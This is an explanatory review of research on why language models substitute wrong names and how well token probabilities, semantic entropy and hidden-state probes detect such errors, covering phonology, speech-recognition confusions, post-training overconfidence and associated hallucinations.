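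McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that has never received audio. They trained a probe to read a word's speech sounds from its embedding, the list of numbers the model first uses to represent a token. The probe predicted the correct sounds for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe trained on random embeddings.

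They then tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it for words that rhyme with "leet" and shifted the embedding away from the direction for the vowel in "leet" and towards the direction for the vowel in "let". As they increased the shift, the model's suggestions tended to change from words with the first vowel to words with the second.

The researchers also found where the model carries this information. They ran the model on two prompts with different words to rhyme and swapped the output of one component at a time. On a scale where 1 means the swap transfers the whole preference for one rhyme over the other, the highest score was 0.48, for an attention head in layer 12. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. The next highest score was 0.19, and the average was 0.002. When the researchers decoded this head's output,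 they got tokens that sounded like the prompt word, some of them in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese script.

Two other heads, both in layer 14, behave in nearly the same way. With all three disabled, the model built rhymes in pieces instead of producing them as single tokens. For example, it wrote "l" and then "ush" to rhyme with "plush". With any one of the three left on, it rhymed normally.

Some of what the probe detects could be spelling. Chinese reduces this problem because most characters don't spell out their sounds. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, tested 17 models on whether pairs of characters sound the same. A Mandarin syllable has an optional opening consonant, a remainder called the final, and a tone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model tested, got 98.4% right when the wrong option differed from the given character in all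 three. It scored over 90% when only the consonant or only the final differed, but 72.7% when only the tone differed. The text-only Qwen2.5 base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, scored between 51% and 56% on tone, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

The models represent tone but hardly use it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read a character's tone well from the embedding alone, before any further processing, yet the model scored only 54.7% on pairs that differed only in tone. Ji and colleagues also tried to shift the model's answers from one sound to another by changing its internal activity. The largest lead in probability they could give the new sound over the old one averaged 0.52 for opening consonants, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tone. A related model trained on audio carried more readable information about all three, but its answers were no easier to change.

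Models can also know how words sound but fail to connect words that sound alike. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) found that models generally beat people at writing out the pronunciation of Chinese characters. In another task, they replaced the characters of common four-character idioms with others that sound the same, which made the written idioms meaningless, and asked for the originals. The human participants, three native-speaking students, got nearly all of them right, while the models did considerably worse.

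The models were much better at finding puns than at recovering the word each pun played on. All of them located the pun more than 90% of the time. They could do this from meaning alone, because the word didn't fit the sentence. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the leading ones, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

### Does this information cause naming errors?

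The tasks in these experiments involve sound. Completing a rhyme requires retrieving similar-sounding words, while naming the ocean around the Java Trench does not. In Dell's account of human speech, however, the sounds of "cat" activate "mat" and "rat" whether or not the speaker wants them. Sound would cause errors through this kind of automatic activation.

Something similar could happen in a language model. The embeddings always carry information about sound, and the rhyming heads could also affect answers to ordinary questions. But the findings on tone show that a model can represent a property without its answers depending on it, and the trouble with homophones suggests that similar-sounding words don't come up easily even when the task requires them. Together with the scarcity of formal errors in LLaVA, these findings make meaning the likelier cause of most swaps in models that read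 and write text.

Researchers could test this directly by collecting wrong names from Llama, disabling its three rhyming heads and asking the same questions again. If sound contributes, the remaining wrong names should sound less like the right ones. Researchers would need names whose spelling and sound don't go together. None of these studies tried this, so the evidence against sound as a cause remains indirect.

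### When the input is speech

Sound clearly causes substitutions in systems that take spoken input. Digital Green, a development organisation, runs FarmerChat, an advice service that lets farmers ask questions aloud. Speech recognition transcribes each question, and a language model answers the transcript. In *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) counted the most common confusions in the service's recordings and gave examples in Hindi.

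| What the farmer meant | What the system wrote | Count |
|---|---|---|
| *davā* (medicine or pesticide) | *dāvā* (claim) | 335 |
| *khād* (fertilizer) | *khādya* (food) | 194 |
| *bīj* (seed) | *bīch* (in between) | 153 |
| *pattā* (leaf) | *patā* (address) | 144 |
| *ropne* (to transplant) | *rokne* (to stop) | 88 |
| *gehūn* (wheat) | *gem* (a non-word) | 81 |
| *mūng* (green gram) | *munh* (mouth) | 74 |

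These counts don't give error rates without the number of times farmers said each word. Some of the counted errors may also reflect the farmer's pronunciation. In 183 of 825 recordings that the team audited, the annotator had noted a standard spelling beside what the farmer actually said. If a reference transcript contains the intended word, a system that accurately writes down a different pronunciation is marked wrong.

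Most of these are formal errors, and they differ from the swaps in trivia questions because a sound-alike usually belongs to a different category from the word it replaces. In this list, wheat and green gram are never replaced by another crop. The resulting phrase usually makes little sense, as with "equivocal vectors" or treating a plant with a "claim".

FarmerChat has no check that uses this. Singh and colleagues report that the language model receives garbled and clean transcripts in the same way, and answers both fluently. Even a perfect measure of that model's confidence might not flag the error, because its answer can be right for the question it received. The uncertainty arose in the speech recogniser, and the transcript doesn't record it.

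Their proposed repair changes only words that never appeared in a collection of about 100,000 farmers' questions, so that it doesn't spoil valid ones. It can therefore restore a garbled crop name, but it would probably miss a mistaken *dāvā* ("claim") if farmers used that word anywhere in the collection. The team has also designed a step to judge whole transcripts and redirect bad ones, but has not yet measured how well it works.

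### Accepting a wrong name in a question

People also miss wrong names that someone else supplies. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson showed in 1981 that people are more likely to notice the wrong name when its meaning is further from that of the right one. The usual explanation is that readers check a word only roughly against what they remember, so they accept a close match.

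The famous example of confusing "Moses" with "Noah" doesn't separate meaning from sound. Both names belong to biblical figures, but they also share a stressed vowel, so the classifier in the aphasia studies would have labeled the pair a mixed error.

Early language models missed the errors in such questions too. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that early or smaller models often answered "two", and suggests that they matched the question to a learned pattern without checking its parts. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a test with many such questions, including one that placed the Sagrada Família in the wrong city. GPT-3-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, gave the expected wrong answer, such as "Antoni Gaudí", 72% of the time. The researchers also reset the model and asked separately where the church is, to check whether it could answer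 correctly, since a model that can't locate the church can't be expected to object to the wrong city.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) varied how close in meaning the wrong word was to the right one. They used 54 trivia questions, each in three versions, and told the models to reply "wrong" if they noticed an error. One question asked which comic strip features Snoopy, described as a black and white dog, cat or mouse depending on the version. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT reported an error in 13% of questions with a close substitute, like "cat", and in 17% with a more distant one, like "mouse". It never reported an error in the correct versions.

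The difference is in the same direction as in humans, but it is small and lost statistical significance when Cai and colleagues removed questions that earlier papers had used as examples. More strikingly, ChatGPT rarely objected to either kind of error. Vicuna, from the same family as the language model inside LLaVA, objected to about 2% of each. When a model nearly always answers, its results show little about which substitutes are harder for it to detect, and the low rates could partly reflect a tendency to avoid saying "wrong".

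These results describe models that are long out of date. The "semantic illusions" that Kim and colleagues counted in October 2026 are a much broader group of errors. The researchers suggest that words in the prompt can make an answer seem appropriate even when it conflicts with what the model has learned, and that step-by-step reasoning can make this worse when the model doesn't correct itself. This may well explain the Moses illusion, but their test doesn't put wrong names in the questions.

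In a closer test, *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other specific terms in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with similar ones. In one method, they added noise to a term's embedding and chose the nearest word in the vocabulary, which could turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". In the other, they had a language model choose a substitute of the same type and similar length. They then asked models to summarise the altered text, rephrase it or answer questions about it, and counted how often the original term reappeared in the output.

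When GPT-4o summarised texts altered by the first method, it restored the original name in 5.35% of cases. Each restoration swaps one real entity for another, even though the text contained the name a faithful summary would use. That name is the target, although it is false, and the true name is the intruder. If a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher and the summary calls him Chinese, a teacher who reads only the summary will miss the mistake.

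The rate fell from 11.81% for terms in the first quarter of the text to 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to the beginning, or that Wikipedia articles put their most important facts there. Summaries also leave out many details from later in a text, and a term the summary omits can't be restored. The share of restored terms among those a summary mentions at all must therefore be higher than 5.35%.

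Larger models made more of these substitutions. GPT-4o restored the original name about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so about twice as often as one with 1 billion. This would be expected if knowledge causes the error, since a model can't restore a name it never learned to associate with the text. Misreading or miscopying is an unlikely explanation, because such slips should become rarer as models improve.

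When Li and colleagues told the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge, the rate fell from over 5% to below 2.5% for GPT-4.1 and by about half for GPT-4o. The models could therefore often keep the altered name when the instructions made clear that they should. Some of the original restorations may have been deliberate attempts to help, since "summarise the given text" doesn't specify how to handle mistakes.

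Li and colleagues attribute the substitutions to the models' overconfidence in what they learned in training. Their counts show which names appear in the output, but not the probabilities the models assigned to those names.

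## Whether token probabilities separate wrong names from right ones

A program can record the probability of every token a model writes with almost no extra computation, and treat a low probability as a warning. If a name has several tokens, the program first has to combine their probabilities into one score. The harder problem is that some wrong names score as high as right ones.

### Scoring a name that spans several tokens

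Suppose a model writes a name in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.99, and only the middle token distinguishes the correct name from a similar one.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.98 + 0.55 + 0.99) / 3 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of the product | 0.81 |
| Lowest token | the smallest of the three | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.98 × 0.55 × 0.99 | 0.53 |

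The average and the geometric mean are high, even though the model gave 45% of its probability at the middle token to something else. The lowest token probability and the product reflect that uncertainty, but the product also shrinks as names get longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59, even though none of them is very uncertain. The geometric mean corrects for length, but each added high-probability token makes the uncertain one count for less. If the name continued for three more tokens at 0.99 each, its geometric mean would rise from 0.81 to 0.90, while the product would barely change.

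Researchers use several scores based on token probabilities. The standard methods in *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) include the lowest token probability and perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *HD-NDEs* (2025) scores a sentence by either the average over its tokens or its least probable token.

Averaging over a whole text makes wrong names even harder to detect, because most of the tokens are routine. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) tested a token-based score on entity errors in FRANK, a collection of faulty summaries. Averaged over every token, the score had an AUROC of 0.531, close to chance. Using only the tokens of named entities raised it to 0.594, which is still poor.

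The choice of score matters less for short answers. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared two scores on trivia answers of one to three tokens from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. The first token's probability gave an AUROC of 0.812, and the average log probability over the whole answer gave 0.806.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

*HACK* measures certainty specifically on slips. Simhi and colleagues counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly six times out of six. For the certainty experiments, they took the known questions from a larger pool of 70,000 and asked them again with 56 prompts. Four prompts were worded like ordinary requests for help, one described two students taking a hard test, and the other 51 were versions of an instruction to answer clearly and accurately.

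They then dropped wrong answers that were within two edits of the target, were synonyms of it, or shared more than half their words with it, to avoid counting variants of the right answer as errors. This would have excluded "East China Sea" as an answer for "South China Sea". The filters removed 10 to 45% of the errors, so the results leave out some of the closest misses.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, ignoring openers such as "The answer is", and by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's. They also used semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

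The cut-off for counting an answer as certain was the score that misclassified the fewest answers, whether wrong answers above it or right answers below it. Suppose four wrong answers score 0.30, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90, and four right ones score 0.55, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.7 misclassifies one of each. Lowering it to 0.5 accepts the right answer at 0.55 but also accepts three wrong ones. Raising it to 0.91 rejects every wrong answer but also rejects three right ones.

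Even with the best cut-off, 9 to 43% of slips counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. For the base version of Mistral-7B, 18% of slips on TriviaQA counted as certain when measured by first-token probability, as did 40% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. With semantic entropy, the figures were 11% and 20%.

Each model has its own cut-off for certainty, so these percentages don't measure an absolute level of certainty. On Natural Questions, by first-token probability, 29% of slips counted as certain in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, compared with 40% in the base version. Yet the instruction-tuned version gives its errors higher probabilities, as noted earlier. It also gives its right answers higher probabilities, which raises the cut-off.

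Many right answers also fell below the cut-off, even though the model had answered all of these questions correctly six times. Because slips are rare, this overlap can make most warnings false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers to known questions were slips, a cut-off that flagged 80% of the slips and 20% of the right answers would flag 40 slips and 190 right answers, so only about one warning in six would be justified. Simhi and colleagues set the cut-off using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which hides this imbalance. They chose equal numbers because using the natural proportions lowered the cut-off and classed even more slips as certain.

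A model that confidently gives a wrong name under one wording is fairly likely to do so again under another. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt styles and calculated how many of these certain slips occurred under both, as a share of those that occurred under either. On Natural Questions, using first-token probability, the overlap averaged 26 to 41%, compared with 5 to 14% for random sets of slips of the same size.

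Slips made with high certainty also tended to start with shorter tokens, and the researchers couldn't identify why. It may be because many different names can begin with the same short fragment, so a model can give the fragment a high probability even when no single name has one. Measures based on the first token would then overstate the model's certainty about the name. This can't be the whole explanation, because semantic entropy uses complete answers and still classed 15 to 31% of slips by the instruction-trained models as certain.

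### What happens to the target's probability

A wrong answer's probability doesn't show whether the correct answer was almost as probable or very unlikely. Yeom and colleagues studied this in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and always took its most probable token.

One study examined the step at which the model starts to write the answer, called the commitment step. When Qwen3.5-9B answered in full sentences, entropy was near zero at most tokens and peaked at this step. But it peaked for right and wrong answers alike, and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.055). The highest peak in a sentence fell exactly on the answer only 20% of the time, so a program can't find the name just by looking for that peak. The probability of the written token also separated right answers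 from wrong ones only weakly in these sentences, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62 at every step around the answer.

For the target, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin one of its accepted names:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)$$

Here $S$ is the set of those first tokens. In one example, where the target was St Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and a few rarer forms brought the total to 0.501. The most probable token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. It could rank first because the target's probability was divided among several forms of the name.

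An error counts as a commitment failure if the target's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. The table gives results for some of the instruction-trained models.

| Model | Commitment failures, share of all errors | Errors where the first token was also wrong, share of all errors | Intruder's average probability in those cases | AUROC of token probability, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
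| Llama 1B | 16% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama 8B | 33% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Llama 70B | 47% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 0.8B | 16% | 3% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 9B | 32% | 6% | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 72B | 41% | 6% | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail even when they encode the right answer. The first column overstates the evidence for this, because in about 80% of commitment failures the model's first token could also begin the target. If the target is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" may come entirely from the probability of "Adam Levine". The researchers acknowledge this problem.

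The paper gives "George Washington Carver" as a wrong answer where the target is George Washington. But it scores answers by whether they match an accepted name as a substring, and the usual form of that test would accept any answer containing "George Washington". The answers marked wrong in this group might therefore include right ones that were cut short or phrased in a way the list of accepted names doesn't cover. That would also explain why the largest models had almost no doubt about the second token in such cases.

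The second column of the table gives firmer evidence, because there the model began with a token that doesn't fit the target even though the target had a substantial share of the probability. These cases make up at most a tenth of errors, and the two probabilities have to be fairly close. If the target has at least 0.2, the wrong token can't have more than 0.8, and on average it had no more than 0.57. In the invented French example, these errors would resemble the case where "Macron" and "Mitterrand" have similar probabilities, not the one where one name is far ahead. A program that checked the probabilities would detect some uncertainty.

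In the large instruction-trained models, most of these errors occur because the wrong name scores higher than the correct one, not because the correct name's probability is split among different spellings. In Qwen 72B, the correct name's leading token typically held over 99% of that name's total probability, so there was little left to combine. Grouping the spellings before choosing an answer corrected only about 2% of such errors in the two largest instruction-trained models.

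Instruction training seems to increase the intruder's lead more than size does. The intruder's average probability rose with size in the instruction-trained models but stayed near 0.3 in most base models. Commitment failures were also common in large base models, at 40% of errors for Llama 70B and 42% for Qwen 72B, so instruction training didn't create them.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the full-sentence answers. In the main text, the total probability of the target's first tokens averaged 0.92 in right answers and 0.77 in wrong ones, but an appendix describes wrong answers in which those tokens had almost no probability at any step. A total of 0.77 would also leave only 0.23 for all other tokens, so the model could hardly choose a wrong name unless that name began with the same token as the target.

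The target's total probability separated wrong names from right ones better than the probability of the written token did, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 in the instruction-trained models. But computing it requires knowing the right answer, so it can't flag errors when the answer is unknown.

### Asking several times

A program can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact text would treat "Indian Ocean" and "the Indian Ocean" as a disagreement, so semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give its standard form:

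$$SE = -\sum_{k} q_k \ln q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_k$ is the number in group $k$, and $q_k$ is that group's share. If six of ten answers mean the Indian Ocean and four mean the Pacific, semantic entropy is about 0.67. If all ten mean the same ocean, it is zero, even if that ocean is wrong.

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree works well when the top candidates have similar probabilities, and for many knowledge gaps. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, which shows that it was guessing. But in the invented example where the wrong name is far ahead, "Mitterrand" had a probability of 0.97. Ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would all be "Mitterrand" about 74% of the time, and they would then get the same agreement score as ten correct answers. Taking more samples wouldn't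 help, because a right answer with a probability of 0.97 would produce the same pattern.

Semantic entropy misses some errors. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), the researcher Sebastian Farquhar said of consistent mistakes that "this new method won't catch that". OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford research group behind the method, notes that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of wrong answer.

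Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY collected ten answers to most questions from four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven sets of tasks. When a model was wrong, all its answers fell into one group in 39 to 99% of cases, depending on the task.

The highest figure, 99%, came from a set of finance texts written to include easily confused entities. This is the closest of the tests to near-miss substitution. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on this set, no better than guessing.

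However, answers in one group don't necessarily contain the same name. The researchers grouped answers whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a whole answer's meaning, were similar enough. Two summaries that differ only in one company's name could easily end up in the same group. Semantic entropy would then be zero, even though the model had given the target in one answer and the intruder in the other.

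A related score that uses degrees of similarity, without grouping, reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the same GPT-5.4 answers, which fits this explanation. The answers must have differed in some informative way, though not necessarily in the names. The same score reached only 0.47 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't a dependable fix.

Token probabilities sometimes helped separate wrong answers from right ones when all the answers agreed. In these cases, the typical wrong answer had more token-level uncertainty than the typical right one on six of the seven tasks. But 21 to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, had less of it than the typical right answer, compared with about 50% for a useless signal.

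Across all of GPT-5.4's answers, Pawar and colleagues' token-based score had an AUROC of 0.56 on the finance texts and 0.63 to 0.81 on the other tasks. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token for this model, so they couldn't use the difference in probability between the top two candidates. Each dataset had at most 200 examples, and on every task the best method's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's.

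### How post-training changes the probabilities

A base model learns only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated checks rate highly. This post-training makes the model more certain of wrong answers as well as right ones.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted those at 0.95 or above. After post-training, 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers scored in that range, but more right answers did too. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, account for both. Each cell gives the base model's figure first, then the post-trained model's.

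| Model | Right answers scoring at least 0.95 | Wrong answers scoring at least 0.95 | Share of answers in that range that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20%, 45% | 0.9%, 10.5% | 4%, 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18%, 61% | 0.4%, 12.8% | 3%, 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11%, 49% | 0.4%, 4.9% | 3%, 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 13%, 45% | 0.6%, 4.8% | 3%, 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25%, 70% | 1.0%, 16.5% | 4%, 23% |

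A score of 0.95 from a base model is a strong sign that the answer is right, but at most a quarter of the base models' right answers scored that high. After post-training, between one in nine and one in four answers with such a score were wrong.

A fixed cut-off exaggerates the change, because a user could set a higher one for the post-trained model. Yeom and colleagues found mixed results when they used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. After instruction training, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.81 to 0.74 for Llama 8B and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Qwen 72B, and by less for the other Llama models. It rose for the four smaller Qwen models, including from 0.32 to 0.81 for the 9B model. But the base versions of those four got at most 3% of questions right and often began with a line break instead of an answer, so their low AUROCs may reflect the format of their answers more than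 their certainty about names.

Huang and colleagues report a much larger drop for semantic entropy, from 0.78 in base models to 0.51, about chance level, after post-training. When they asked the same question repeatedly, 68% of the near-certain errors came back, which explains why sampling fails on those errors. This repetition doesn't explain the fall to chance level over all answers, because at least 83% of the post-trained models' errors scored below 0.95.

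The paper attributes most of the post-trained models' extra confidence to changes in their weights rather than to the chat format, but its own test suggests that the format matters a good deal. When the post-trained models were given the same plain prompts as the base models, their near-certain errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B. The base models had made 63, 92 and 18 such errors, so removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral and 85% of it for Llama. These counts differ from those in the main experiment, where the base version of Qwen3-8B made 50 such errors and the post-trained version made 1,768, so estimates of how many times more errors the post-trained models make are only rough.

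Other work also suggests that the format affects a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also repeats Kalai and colleagues' argument that most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

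The type of post-training may also matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes research showing that reward models, which score answers during training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, improved accuracy more than training on example answers but left models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the same kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's confidence and worsened its calibration on mathematics problems. Neither reinforcement learning study is about names, but developers now train many models this way.

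Reinforcement learning often produces models that reason in writing before they answer, which also makes it harder to check names by their token probabilities. If the reasoning has already arrived at "Pacific Ocean", the model only has to copy the name into its answer, and the probability there will be high whether the name is right or wrong. Any doubt would have shown up in the token probabilities where the name first appeared in the reasoning.

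Huang and colleagues tried to reduce confident errors during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Their method limits how far this training can widen the gap between the two answers' scores. It cut near-certain errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with standard preference training. Five methods applied after training, including an entropy cut-off, removed at most 8% of near-certain errors when each had to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

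### Which errors a cut-off can catch

Despite these failures, token probabilities catch a large share of errors. With the best cut-offs in *HACK*, 57 to 91% of the errors on questions the model could answer fell on the uncertain side. In most of the errors where Yeom and colleagues found clear evidence of the target, the wrong name led by only a small margin, and its average probability was between 0.31 and 0.57 in the instruction-trained models. When a model doesn't know the answer, its probability is often spread over many candidates, especially in base models. Even with an AUROC of 0.75, a program that can send doubtful names to a person or a database can check the riskiest ones first.

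The errors that escape detection seem to differ from those that are caught. Huang and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B's near-certain errors, the correct name's tokens usually ranked far down the list of candidates. A cut-off on output probabilities can't recover a name that has almost no probability. The models' near-certain errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, so many could be knowledge gaps, but the researchers didn't test whether the models could give the right answer under other conditions.

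None of these studies sorts its errors by how similar the wrong name is to the right one, so they don't show whether probabilities detect substitutions of similar names better or worse than other errors. If similar names compete for probability, the two should often have nearly equal probabilities, which would make these errors easier to detect. But similar names are more likely to share their first tokens, so any score based on the start of the name would miss the model's uncertainty between them, and methods that group answers by meaning may count both names as the same answer.

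Researchers could settle this with data they already have. They would need to rate how similar each wrong name is to the target in meaning, sound and spelling, then calculate a separate AUROC for each level of similarity, using the same right answers each time. They would also need to keep the wrong names that *HACK* discarded for being too close to the target, and check by hand that each one refers to something else.

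## Whether a model's internal states distinguish a wrong name from a right one

A model can give a wrong name the same token probability as a right one but produce the two through different internal processes. Its hidden states contain far more detail than its output probabilities. Probes that read these states are good at detecting answers the model produced with little knowledge of the subject, but much worse at detecting a wrong name that the model strongly associates with the subject.

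### How a model recalls a fact

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes recall in three steps, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues. Its example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which the model should complete with "Honolulu".

The hidden state for "Obama" starts out representing little more than the token itself, and each early layer adds information about the man. In the middle layers, attention heads copy this information to the last word of the prompt, "of", where the model predicts what comes next. In the upper layers, the model reads out the requested attribute, which raises the score of "Honolulu".

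*Contrastive Projection* (2026) partly shows what enrichment adds by translating the difference between two hidden states in Phi-2, a small model, into tokens. Real names produced related facts, such as "alternating current" for Tesla and "radioactivity" for Curie, while invented names produced only fragments of the names. The hidden states for two real people also differed less from each other than either did from the state for an invented person, which suggests that a swap between real names will be harder to detect than an invented name.

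Recall can fail because the model has learned nothing about a person, so enrichment adds little and the upper layers have nothing to read out. It can also fail when the model has learned a lot, because the upper layers can read out the wrong item. Obama lived and worked in Chicago, so the enriched hidden state for his name may well point to Chicago as well as Honolulu, where he was born.

### How researchers train a probe

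To train a probe, researchers ask a model many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and training had set $w$ to (1.5, −1) and $b$ to −1. An answer with the state (2, 0.5) would get a total of 1.5 and a $p$ of 0.82. An answer with the state (0.4, 1.2) would get a total of −1.6 and a $p$ of 0.17. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible, and researchers then test the probe on answers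 it hasn't seen.

A probe can rely on any difference between the right and wrong answers in its training set. If most of the wrong answers are about obscure people, the probe can score well by detecting obscurity, but it will then miss a wrong answer about someone famous.

### Wrong answers that depend on an association

Cheang and colleagues tested whether probes have this weakness. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention to the person's name blocked and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. If the model was using what it had learned about that person, blocking the name should change the prediction a lot.

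They measured the shift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ before and after blocking. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. Suppose a model is choosing between two cities. If blocking "Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53. If the probability falls only to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.01.

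A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace illustrates the first. The second would be a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland. (The paper also offers "Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct use of the association. In fact he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

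LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. If every correct answer also came from an association, then 1,406 of 4,912 association-driven answers, or about 29%, were wrong. That is probably an underestimate, because the cut-off for association is the correct answers' average, so many correct answers must fall below it and would not count as association-driven. If half did, the share of wrong answers would be about 45%.

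Associated hallucinations made up 16% of all errors, but the share depended heavily on how well known the person was. Among people with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. Among those with the most-viewed pages, 14% were associated and 34% were unassociated. A model therefore makes fewer errors about famous people, but a larger share of those errors are associated.

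Cheang and colleagues then disturbed the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, one layer at a time. The same layers mattered for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but the disturbances had much weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations. The last-token states of unassociated hallucinations were similar to one another, presumably because little information about the individual had reached that position. The states of associated hallucinations were scattered among those of correct answers.

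They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs of the probes and two simpler signals for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
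| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last-token probe picks up information about associated hallucinations that the answer's probability doesn't, since the probe scored 0.69, well above chance, and the probability scored only 0.49. The signal is still weak. At one threshold, detection caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. With LLaMA's counts, that would mean about 850 errors caught and 1,100 false alarms. Mistral's last-token probe did slightly worse, at 0.63.

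The researchers' sorting of the errors probably exaggerates the contrast. Blocking a name shifts a sharply peaked distribution more than one already spread over many names, so the errors above the cut-off are likely to be the confident ones. That makes it less surprising that probability can't separate them from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting guarantees a difference in attention, but reply that disturbing the other hidden states, which played no part in the sorting, gave the same pattern.

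Training a model to refuse ran into the same problem. When the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse on unassociated hallucinations and keep its correct answers, it refused 82% of new unassociated cases. But it refused associated cases about as often as questions it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

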